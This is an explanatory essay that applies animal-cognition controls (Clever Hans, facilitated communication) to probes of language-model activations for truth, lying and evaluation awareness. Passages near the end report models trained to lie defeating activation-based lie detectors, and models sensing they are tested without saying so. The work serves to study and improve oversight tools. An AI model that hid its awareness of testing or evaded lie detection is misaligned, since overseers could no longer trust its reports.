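Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, studied how facilitators could fail to notice that they were producing the answers themselves. They asked students to act as facilitators for a partner who rested two fingers on theirs. The students heard yes-or-no questions through headphones and tried to sense which key their partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the researchers and heard no questions. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, and on average credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers.

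In another experiment, some students first watched a film promoting the method and others watched one debunking it. The choice of film had no detectable effect on how many questions they got right, but students who saw the promotional film gave their partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% for those who saw the debunking. So people's beliefs about the method affected whom they credited, but not where the answers came from. A researcher's sincere impression that the answers come from the subject is therefore weak evidence that they do, even when the researcher has heard the case against it.

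A questioner who doesn't know the answer exposes the problem in both cases, but the problems differ. Hans got the answer from a person and tapped it himself, using a real ability to detect movements that most people missed rather than arithmetic. In facilitated communication, the facilitator supplied the answer and the client might contribute nothing.

Researchers can tell whether a questioner is cueing a subject or producing the answers alone by using a subject who has no answers to give. In the experiment by Wegner and colleagues, students kept producing correct answers for a partner who had heard no questions, so the answers came from the students. Von Osten would have got no taps without his horse, because the horse did the tapping, even though his cues guided it.

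### Simpler ways to succeed

An animal that gets no cues may still reach the right answer by a simpler method than researchers have in mind. In the 1960s, Farrer trained chimpanzees to pick the picture that matched a sample from several choices. Royka and colleagues recount in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* that the chimpanzees soon got over 90% right, as if they had grasped the idea of "the same". Further control conditions showed that they had instead learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation.

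Testing a chimpanzee with new pictures can show whether it is matching or has memorised 17 rules, because the memorised rules don't cover pictures it has never seen. The amount of training material can affect which strategy an animal adopts. Royka and colleagues describe pigeons that memorised individual answers when they trained on a small set, such as 24 images, but learned a general rule when the set was much larger, up to 768.

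But new examples don't help if they allow the same shortcut as the old ones. Suppose a monkey has to choose the card with more dots, and every dot has an area of 1. Four dots cover twice the area of two, so the monkey could get the right answer by choosing the card with more ink. To prevent this, a researcher might give both cards a total area of 4, with two dots of area 2 on one and four dots of area 1 on the other. But then the monkey could choose the card with smaller dots. To block that strategy as well, the researcher has to vary the size of the dots so that it doesn't predict their number.

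When Brannon and Terrace studied number in macaques, one well-chosen control was not enough, because equalising one feature can turn another into a clue. According to Royka and colleagues, they ended up using seven sets of images, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without number. Truth probes can have the same problem. A researcher who finds that false sentences are longer might even out the lengths by adding "in fact" to some of the true ones, but then those words predict the label.

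### Morgan's canon and its critics

People usually justify preferring the simpler explanation by a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, we must not interpret an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". Someone who followed this rule would have favoured "Hans is watching the questioner" over "Hans can add" before anyone ran an experiment.

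"Lower" is hard to define. Royka and colleagues take the canon as advice to prefer the simplest explanation, but an explanation that uses a lower faculty isn't always simpler. A single matching rule is simpler than 17 memorised ones, yet most people would consider memorising the lower ability. "Lower" might also mean older in evolution, but that wouldn't let us rank a language model's abilities, because the model didn't inherit them from ancestors.

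A better definition is that one faculty is higher than another if it lets an animal do everything the other allows, and more. Matching is then higher than memorising, because it also works on new pictures. But when two faculties differ in this way, researchers can test the animal on something only the higher one allows. Here they can try new pictures, and because the result is evidence for one explanation over the other, they no longer need the canon.

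The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that the canon guards against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but its general preference for lower faculties makes researchers more likely to deny an ability the animal has. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) quotes with approval his remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would abandon the canon entirely. He argues that, regardless of which explanation involves the lower faculty, researchers should accept one only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, and should otherwise suspend judgement.

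A cautious researcher can avoid hasty claims about clever horses by suspending judgement. Morgan's canon may still be useful as a reminder to think of rival explanations, but it is a poor reason to believe one of them.

Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for defining a mental ability by reference to humans while exaggerating how well humans do it. A test built on such a definition may be impossible for any animal to pass, and perhaps for any human. Requiring a language model to have perfectly coherent beliefs would be an example.

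*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a case in which researchers seem to have denied a real ability. They were testing whether dogs understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Experimenters put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers first concluded that they lacked this understanding. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the treat. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

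Even Pfungst may have gone slightly too far. When he planned his experiments, he reasoned that failure would leave Hans's ability unproven, but he later concluded that Hans could not count. He was probably right, but a horse that had earned bread and carrots for years by watching people would have had little reason to count, even if it could.

### Applying these methods to language models

Several researchers have proposed bringing the methods of animal psychology to AI. Royka and colleagues recommend that researchers design controls as if trying to refute their own claim, vary the test material, and study how a subject fails as well as how often. They also recommend keeping claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it, and giving the subject a fair chance to succeed.

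Researchers can describe a behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on. Researchers can call this "functional" teaching because it has the effect of teaching, without deciding whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, calling information "decodable" from a language model's activations leaves open what the model does with that information.

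Voudouris and colleagues stress that researchers have to avoid both overrating and underrating a model. Their example of underrating comes from arithmetic. Language models have made mistakes on sums with large numbers partly because they read text in tokens, which may each contain several digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

Millière and Rathkopf name two ways of underrating a model. "Auxiliary oversight" means blaming a failure on a missing ability when something else caused it. For instance, a model that is sensitive to grammar may still fail when asked which of two sentences is better English, because the question also requires it to make an explicit judgement. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a strategy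 because humans don't use it. A strange-looking method for addition still counts as an ability to add if it is general, rather than a set of memorised sums.

These proposals mostly concern behavioural tests, in which researchers give a model a problem and score its answer. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) reviews a good example of a control for such a test. The test uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the model has to say what is too large. Researchers removed the first half of such sentences, which should have made the questions unanswerable, but models still scored above chance. Some of their success on the full test must therefore have come from associations between words.

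Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside models because this can reveal why a model failed, but they warn that a decoded feature may contribute little to what the network does. None of the four proposals explains in detail how to adapt an animal psychologist's controls to a probe.

### Controls for activations

Most of the controls have a fairly close counterpart:

| Control for animals or people | Counterpart for activations |
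|---|---|
| The questioner doesn't know the answer | The wording of the test sentences doesn't predict their labels |
| Nobody else present knows it either | Researchers choose the prompts, layer and analysis before seeing test results |
| The partner hears no questions | The decoder gets the text without the activations, or learns arbitrary labels |
| Facilitator and client see different pictures | A verbalizer gets activations from one text and a question that hints at another |
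| The animal sees new pictures | The probe is scored on new subjects and sentence forms |
| The questioner gives the signal on purpose | Researchers add a suspected cue to neutral text and watch the decoder's output |

Researchers ordinarily test a probe on new sentences without giving it their labels, but this doesn't rule out cueing, because the probe can rely on a connection between wording and labels that it learned in training. Suppose 90% of the true sentences in a collection are short and 90% of the false ones are long. On a random sample set aside for testing, a probe that responds only to length will get about 90% right. To match the questioner who doesn't know the answer, researchers need a test set in which length doesn't predict truth. If half the true sentences and half the false ones are short, the length probe will get 50%, while a probe that responds to truth should do as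 well as before.

Such a set is harder to arrange than Pfungst's trials were. Hans got the problem from a card and the cue from a person, so Pfungst could remove the cue and keep the card. A language model gets both from the same sentence, so researchers can't remove the wording and still ask whether the sentence is true. Brannon and Terrace had a similar problem, because they couldn't show a monkey four dots that had no size. Like them, researchers can keep varying what they can't remove, so that no single feature of the wording correlates with whether the sentence is true.

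If a probe does worse on rewritten sentences, it may have depended on a cue that the rewriting removed, or the new sentences may be unlike those it was trained on. Pfungst had a similar worry about the blinkers, which might have upset the horse. He compared trials in which Hans wore them but could see the questioner with trials in which he wore them and couldn't. Researchers can likewise rewrite the sentences but keep the suspected cue. If the probe does well on those and badly on rewritten sentences without the cue, the rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

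In other respects, language models are much easier to study than horses. Hans refused to work with most people, and Pfungst lost access to him before he could repeat some of the experiments. Researchers who have a copy of a model can run the same sentence through it repeatedly without changing it. Pfungst could control only what Hans saw and heard, but these researchers can also give a decoder activations from a different sentence, or change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

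The biggest difference between Hans and a probed model is that Hans tapped his answers himself. Researchers calculate a probe's score from the model's activations, and the model may never produce an answer of its own. Facilitated communication is therefore a closer comparison, especially for verbalizers. A simple probe has learned only what its training data taught it, but a verbalizer is a language model with wide knowledge of the world, so it can supply a plausible answer itself, as a facilitator can.

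A decoder may fail a control because it is a bad decoder, so its failure is weaker evidence about what the model knows than Hans's failures were about what Hans knew. A facilitator can fail in the same way. One of the Finnish children could type short words without help. Shown a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, she produced nonsense when a facilitator held her hand, but on her own she typed what was in the picture, leaving out only a space.

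## Cues in the test sentences and labels

A truth probe can use anything in the activations that predicts the labels. Activations reflect much besides truth, including which words a sentence contains, its length, its topic, how familiar its names are and how probable its wording is. If the true and false sentences in a dataset differ in any of these ways, a probe can score well without detecting truth.

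### A probe that reads "not"

Suppose a researcher collects true sentences such as "Paris is in France" and makes false ones by adding "not". A probe that detects only the word "not" will classify every sentence correctly. It will also correctly classify sentences about cities that weren't in the training set, because the researcher made them the same way.

The researcher could make the false sentences by swapping countries instead, but then a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and the country go together. Using all four kinds of sentence blocks both shortcuts:

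| Sentence | City and country go together (*m*) | Contains "not" (*n*) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | true |
| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | true |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | false |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | false |

A linear probe given only *m* and *n* computes a score a·m + b·n. The true sentences score a and b, and the false ones score 0 and a + b. Both pairs sum to a + b, so no choice of weights can put both true sentences above both false ones, and the AUC is always 0.5. If a linear probe does well on a model's activations for such a set, it must be using something beyond these two cues, perhaps because the model has combined them itself.

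In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well surface cues predict the labels in published test sets. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. The researchers reduced every answer to six numbers, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. A logistic regression on these numbers identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the questions. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The right response to a misconception is often a denial, so true answers in this benchmark tend to contain "not" more often than false ones.

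HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, had much stronger cues. Its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. Without using a language model, the same six numbers gave an AUC of 0.973, slightly higher than the 0.964 of the probe that separated valid conclusions from foils.

### Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth classifier, a small neural network trained on a language model's activations. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. To prevent the classifier from succeeding by memorising facts about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it did well.

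Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and layer. They then negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three late layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
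| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The negated facts were about half true and half false, so most results in the middle row are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would treat "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true and be correct about 18% of the time. A probe that detected whether a sentence was both true and free of negation would call every negated sentence false and be correct about half the time. The results for facts fall between these two accuracies.

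The model may have caused some of the probe's errors. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested language models on several negation benchmarks and found that larger ones were even less sensitive to negation. If the LLaMA model was also insensitive to "not", it may have treated "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, and a probe that accurately read its beliefs would have been marked wrong. Asking the model about the same negated sentences would help to show whether the errors came from the probe or the model.

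Another possibility is that the activations did contain the truth of negated sentences, but in a direction that affirmative sentences couldn't reveal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work which found that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements mixes general truth with something that depends on whether the statement is negated. Suppose activations had two numbers:

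- true affirmative sentences: (1, 2)
- false affirmative sentences: (−1, −2)
- true negated sentences: (1, −2)
- false negated sentences: (−1, 2)

The first number follows truth in every sentence, while the second reverses in negated sentences. A probe built from the averages of the affirmative sentences has the direction (2, 4). It scores true negated sentences −6 and false ones 6, so it misclassifies both. If the training set has as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, the second number averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four kinds of sentence correctly.

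Levinstein and Herrmann's retraining data included negated sentences, but only about 550 among more than 16,000 statements. The retrained probes' poor results therefore don't show that there was no general truth direction.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels cause much of this trouble, and in 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If it worked, it might reveal what a model represents as true, even on questions no human could answer.

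The researcher gives the model a question with each of two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations. The average over all the "Yes" versions is subtracted from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", and the results are rescaled. This is supposed to remove the trace of the answer words themselves. A probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

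(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part penalises inconsistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second part penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

This formula uses no labels. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to satisfy it. Their probes often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they needed one piece of outside information for that. They assumed they could choose the end that gave the better accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

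Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the formula as well as knowledge does. For example, a probe could return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if a question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two values always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might still favour probes that track knowledge.

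The researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed." CCS and two other methods that use no labels had classified the reviews accurately without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

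In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words matched, since "positive" or "negative" appeared once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes had found the beliefs of a simulated character.

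In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then repeated her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The other two methods mostly kept giving the right answers. Word matching can't explain the CCS result so easily.

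Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain statements and their negations. Their probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. At one of these layers, they gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, which satisfies both parts of the formula almost perfectly. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

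More rules of logic wouldn't solve the problem. The probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict what they write, and a consistent person's beliefs obey the same rules as knowledge.

### Cluster-Norm

"Banana" can distract CCS even though the word appears in both versions of a prompt and would be expected to cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" version of a prompt exceeds the "negative" version by 3 if the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 1 if it ends in "Shed". The usual correction subtracts the average difference, 2,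 which leaves 1 for every "Banana" prompt and −1 for every "Shed" prompt. A probe can then satisfy the formula by telling the words apart.

Their fix, Cluster-Norm, first sorts the prompts into groups with similar activations, ideally one for each added word, and then makes the correction within each group. In the example, this gives 3 − 3 and 1 − 1, which are both zero. To avoid removing knowledge as well, Cluster-Norm groups prompts by the average of the activations for each prompt's two versions. Since one version is true and the other false, truth should cancel out of this average and not affect the grouping.

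With random words added, Cluster-Norm raised the average accuracy of CCS probes on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. When the text included Alice's opinion, Cluster-Norm raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.77, but only a few of the uncorrected probes on this model had tracked her opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that her opinion had a weaker effect across other models than Farquhar and colleagues had found, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of the three models they tried.

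Cluster-Norm can remove only features that the two versions of a prompt share. "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" differ in whether they are commonly believed, just as they differ in truth, so Cluster-Norm wouldn't remove the common-belief feature. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. When they told the model to interpret claims literally, or to answer as a careful professor, CCS accuracy rose from about 0.65 to about 0.75, with or without Cluster-Norm.

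### How far truth probes transfer now

Probes trained with labels have done better since. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some language models lack a consistent truth direction, but more capable models tend to have one, especially when the test includes negation. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them, on question answering, and on statements whose truth depended on information supplied in the prompt. The failures on negation in the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested are therefore a poor guide to how a well-trained probe performs on a strong model today.

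A probe that works on new sentences may still fail in situations where a model has reasons to say something false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a false answer in character and a true answer from the ordinary assistant, then checked whether eight existing probes scored the true answers higher.

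At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built tests that set truth against a suspected cue. In the likelihood test, earlier examples made the model more likely to give a false answer. In the compliance test, the user asked for an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply was either "(13)", which was correct, or "[11]", which wasn't. These are the AUCs for some of the probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

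| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

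The second and third probes seemed good until both answers had the same prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the existing probes scored far enough below chance to suggest that they were classifying obedient answers as true. The remaining probe had an AUC of only 0.20 when each answer followed its own prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. Its perfect score on the compliance test isn't surprising, since they had trained it on examples where the obedient answer was false. Its success with the characters is more impressive, because they hadn't trained it on any. But on another model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for specific cues and still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some cue that nobody had tested must have caused the low score.

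*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports a similar gap between kinds of lying. Across 31 models, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector based on activations did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

### Unfamiliar names

Probes can also confuse truth with how familiar a sentence's subject is. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sixteen models with a method called P-StaT. Besides true and false statements, it used statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models' training data probably included text about Bikini Bottom but not about Norminsk.

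They first trained probes to accept only true statements. They then retrained the probes with the invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many true statements the probes had accepted but now rejected. For word definitions, this was 32.7% of all the true statements tested, or nearly half of those the probes had originally accepted. It was only 4.5% for medical statements and 2.1% for the locations of cities. Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 4.1%. Relabelling random noise changed at most 2.6%, so the large shift in definitions wasn't just caused by adding arbitrary inputs to the true examples.

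These changes suggest that how a probe classifies a real definition can depend heavily on how researchers label nonsense. Dies and colleagues describe the changes as the model retracting beliefs, but that seems wrong because the model and its activations stayed the same and only the probe's labels changed.

They also put invented statements in the prompt and asked the models directly whether real statements were true. The models changed their answers least often about definitions, both as a share of all statements and as a share of those they had first called true. So the probes' instability poorly predicted which of the models' own answers would change.

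### Keeping the template and changing the content

Wording can mislead even a decoder that has not been trained. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. They gave a small Qwen model prompts in which an authoritative source stated a true fact and a weaker source denied it. Each prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". The lens gave words such as "false" and "myth" roughly 2,000 to 50,000 times the probability it gave them in plain factual prompts. This looked like a strong internal reaction to conflicting evidence.

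But the plain prompts had endings like "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which is naturally followed by a noun, whereas "The claim that … is" is naturally followed by a verdict, whether or not anyone disagrees. So the researchers reused the conflict template and had the weaker source agree. Words of refutation were still about 250 to 3,000 times as probable as in the plain prompts. Adding the conflict made them only about ten times more probable again, and the statistical evidence for that increase was marginal.

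The same control overturned another finding, an apparent sign of hidden uncertainty. Words like "maybe" and "depends" became more probable when a user stated a false belief, but they became just as probable when the user stated a true belief in the same template.

One result is still good evidence that the activations reflected more than the template. The template raised the probability of both supporting and refuting words, so the researchers compared the two. Refuting words outweighed supporting words in 18 of the 20 prompts with conflict, and supporting words outweighed refuting words in 17 of the 20 with agreement. This isn't evidence that the activations reflected the truth, because the claims in the conflict prompts were true. The model gave too much weight to whichever source came last, and often then called those true claims false.

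### Controls for the test material

Matched foils can make every word appear equally often in true and false sentences, as in "Paris is in France", "Madrid is in Spain", "Paris is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France". This rules out individual words and length as cues, but not combinations of words, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together. The logic problems on which a model always answered YES also had closely matched foils, but a probe still did fairly well without the premises because false conclusions tended to sound less plausible.

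Researchers can keep the conclusion alone from predicting the label by using each conclusion twice, once with premises that support it and once with premises that don't. For example, "Anna is taller than Carl" follows if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, but not if Carl is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Anna.

**A text-only baseline** measures how well the labels can be predicted without the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows. A score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but five sixths of the way from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7. When Garg compared four well-known probing studies with a text-only floor, some of their claims held up, while the text largely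 explained others.

A baseline can measure how much the wording gives away only if it has little knowledge of the world. The six features used by Namjoo and colleagues can't contain much such knowledge, so their success must come from the way people wrote the answers. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model, trained to pick the right TruthfulQA answer without seeing the question, reached 83%. Some of that may come from subtler cues, but some surely comes from knowledge, since a model that knows the facts can often recognise a false answer without the question. Its score therefore doesn't show how much the wording gives away.

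A high baseline also doesn't prove that the probe used the cue. If both the wording and the model's knowledge predict the labels, the probe might rely on either. Researchers have to remove the cue to find out which. Namjoo and colleagues did this by repeatedly dropping the pair of answers that contributed most to the pattern, then restoring any pairs that proved harmless. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 questions, on which their six features had an AUC of only 0.528. The remaining questions may still contain cues that those features don't measure.

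**Holding out whole topics or structures** catches probes that have memorised facts about a topic or the quirks of one sentence pattern, but not probes that rely on a cue all the topics share. Azaria and Mitchell held out each subject in turn, but hardly any of their statements on any subject contained negations, so their tests couldn't reveal a cue that fails on negated statements. Researchers should vary the grammar of test sentences as well as the topic.

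A probe's score can fall on new material for more than one reason. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity the task required. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data contained less information, so the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to the range between the floor and the best possible score, the probe did about as well as before.

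**Negation** reverses whether a sentence is true but keeps most of its words, and **paraphrase** rewords a sentence without changing whether it is true. Researchers need to negate both true and false sentences because a probe may treat "not" as a sign of falsehood. Such a probe will correctly lower its score when "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in France", but it will also lower its score when "Paris is in Spain" becomes "Paris is not in Spain", which is true.

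A probe that passes these tests may still be detecting whether most people believe a sentence or whether scientists accept it, since both properties, like truth, change under negation and survive paraphrase. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can ever rule out all such alternatives, because they can train only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and other people usually accept those sentences too. Sentences that the model is known to be wrong about would help with this problem.

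### When a cue is how the model tracks truth

Reading a correlate of truth doesn't always count against a probe. Someone who has never been to Norway may accept "Oslo is in Norway" because it fits everything she has read, and we would still say she has a belief about Oslo. A model might likewise track truth by how well a sentence fits its training text. If so, a probe that detected this fit would be reading the state the model relies on.

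This reply is plausible when the cue is likelihood or familiarity, but much less so when it is the word "not" or sentence length. A model that took every sentence containing "not" to be false would be wrong about many ordinary sentences. Such a cue predicts the labels in a test set only because of how someone built the set.

For the more plausible cues, researchers can test the model on cases where the cue and the truth disagree. If the model accepts likely falsehoods and rejects unlikely truths, it may well use likelihood to track truth. If it gets these cases right, it must track truth in some other way, and a probe that follows likelihood does not detect it.

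Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes track truth or likelihood. Probes trained on plain facts still ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly when the prompt made false answers more likely, so they weren't just tracking how likely an answer was in its context. But a falsehood made likely by a few examples in the prompt differs from one that is likely because it appeared thousands of times in the training data. Common myths would be a better test of the second kind. TruthfulQA contains many of them, but researchers would first need to remove the negation cue.

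## Cues from the researcher's own prompts and analysis choices

Researchers can cue their own results without noticing, much as von Osten cued his horse for years. This can happen when they write the prompts that define a concept or choose which of many results to report. Better test sentences don't prevent it, because the cue comes from the method.

The best-studied case is evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Researchers want to read it from activations because models don't reliably mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* recounts that the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

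### Contrast prompts

Researchers don't know which prompts make the model suspect a test, so they can't label prompts that way. Instead, they write two sets of contrast prompts, one announcing a test and one suggesting ordinary use, and subtract the second set's average activation from the first's to get a direction.

One widely used set has 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead asked a model whether it was aware of being evaluated, and contrasted the activations for the answers "(A)" and "(B)", one of which meant yes.

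Subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for being tested and one for formality. If the test prompt gives (1, 3) and a chatty ordinary prompt gives (0, 0), the direction is (1, 3), which mostly measures formality. If the ordinary prompt is formal and gives (0, 3), the direction is (1, 0), which measures only being tested. A researcher may consider both ordinary prompts equally suitable.

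The forum post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes an extreme case. A probe for whether a model knew that someone was monitoring it had an AUC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the AUC to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference.

Matching the two sets of prompts more closely should help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that its 16 pairs are unlikely to capture unrelated features because they match in style, length and topic. But prompts that match in these ways can still differ in other features of their wording.

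### One task in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters using 36 pairs of framings. Each pair combined one of six ways of framing a prompt as a test with one of six ways of framing it as ordinary use. The task text was always identical.

Noël used the direction from each pair to classify 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. The score was the AUC's greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so AUCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both counted as 0.2.

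The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The three examples below used the same test framing, which told the model that overseers were watching it. Only the ordinary-use framing changed. The last column gives the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
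| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they wrote the agent framing, but that it shrinks if they wrote the private-chat framing. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

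Four models are very few for a correlation, and random noise would also produce both signs. To check for noise, Noël split the test prompts in half and calculated each pair's trend on both halves. Adjusted for the smaller samples, the correlation between the two sets of trends was 0.87, so the wording had a repeatable effect. Noël also found correlations of both signs with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

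The directions themselves differed too. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but with different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, partly because the task text appeared on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancelled out. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. They still had something in common, which could be the concept of being tested or some other feature of Noël's test framings.

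Published studies disagree in much the same way about whether scores rise with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rose with size across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports no consistent increase across 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

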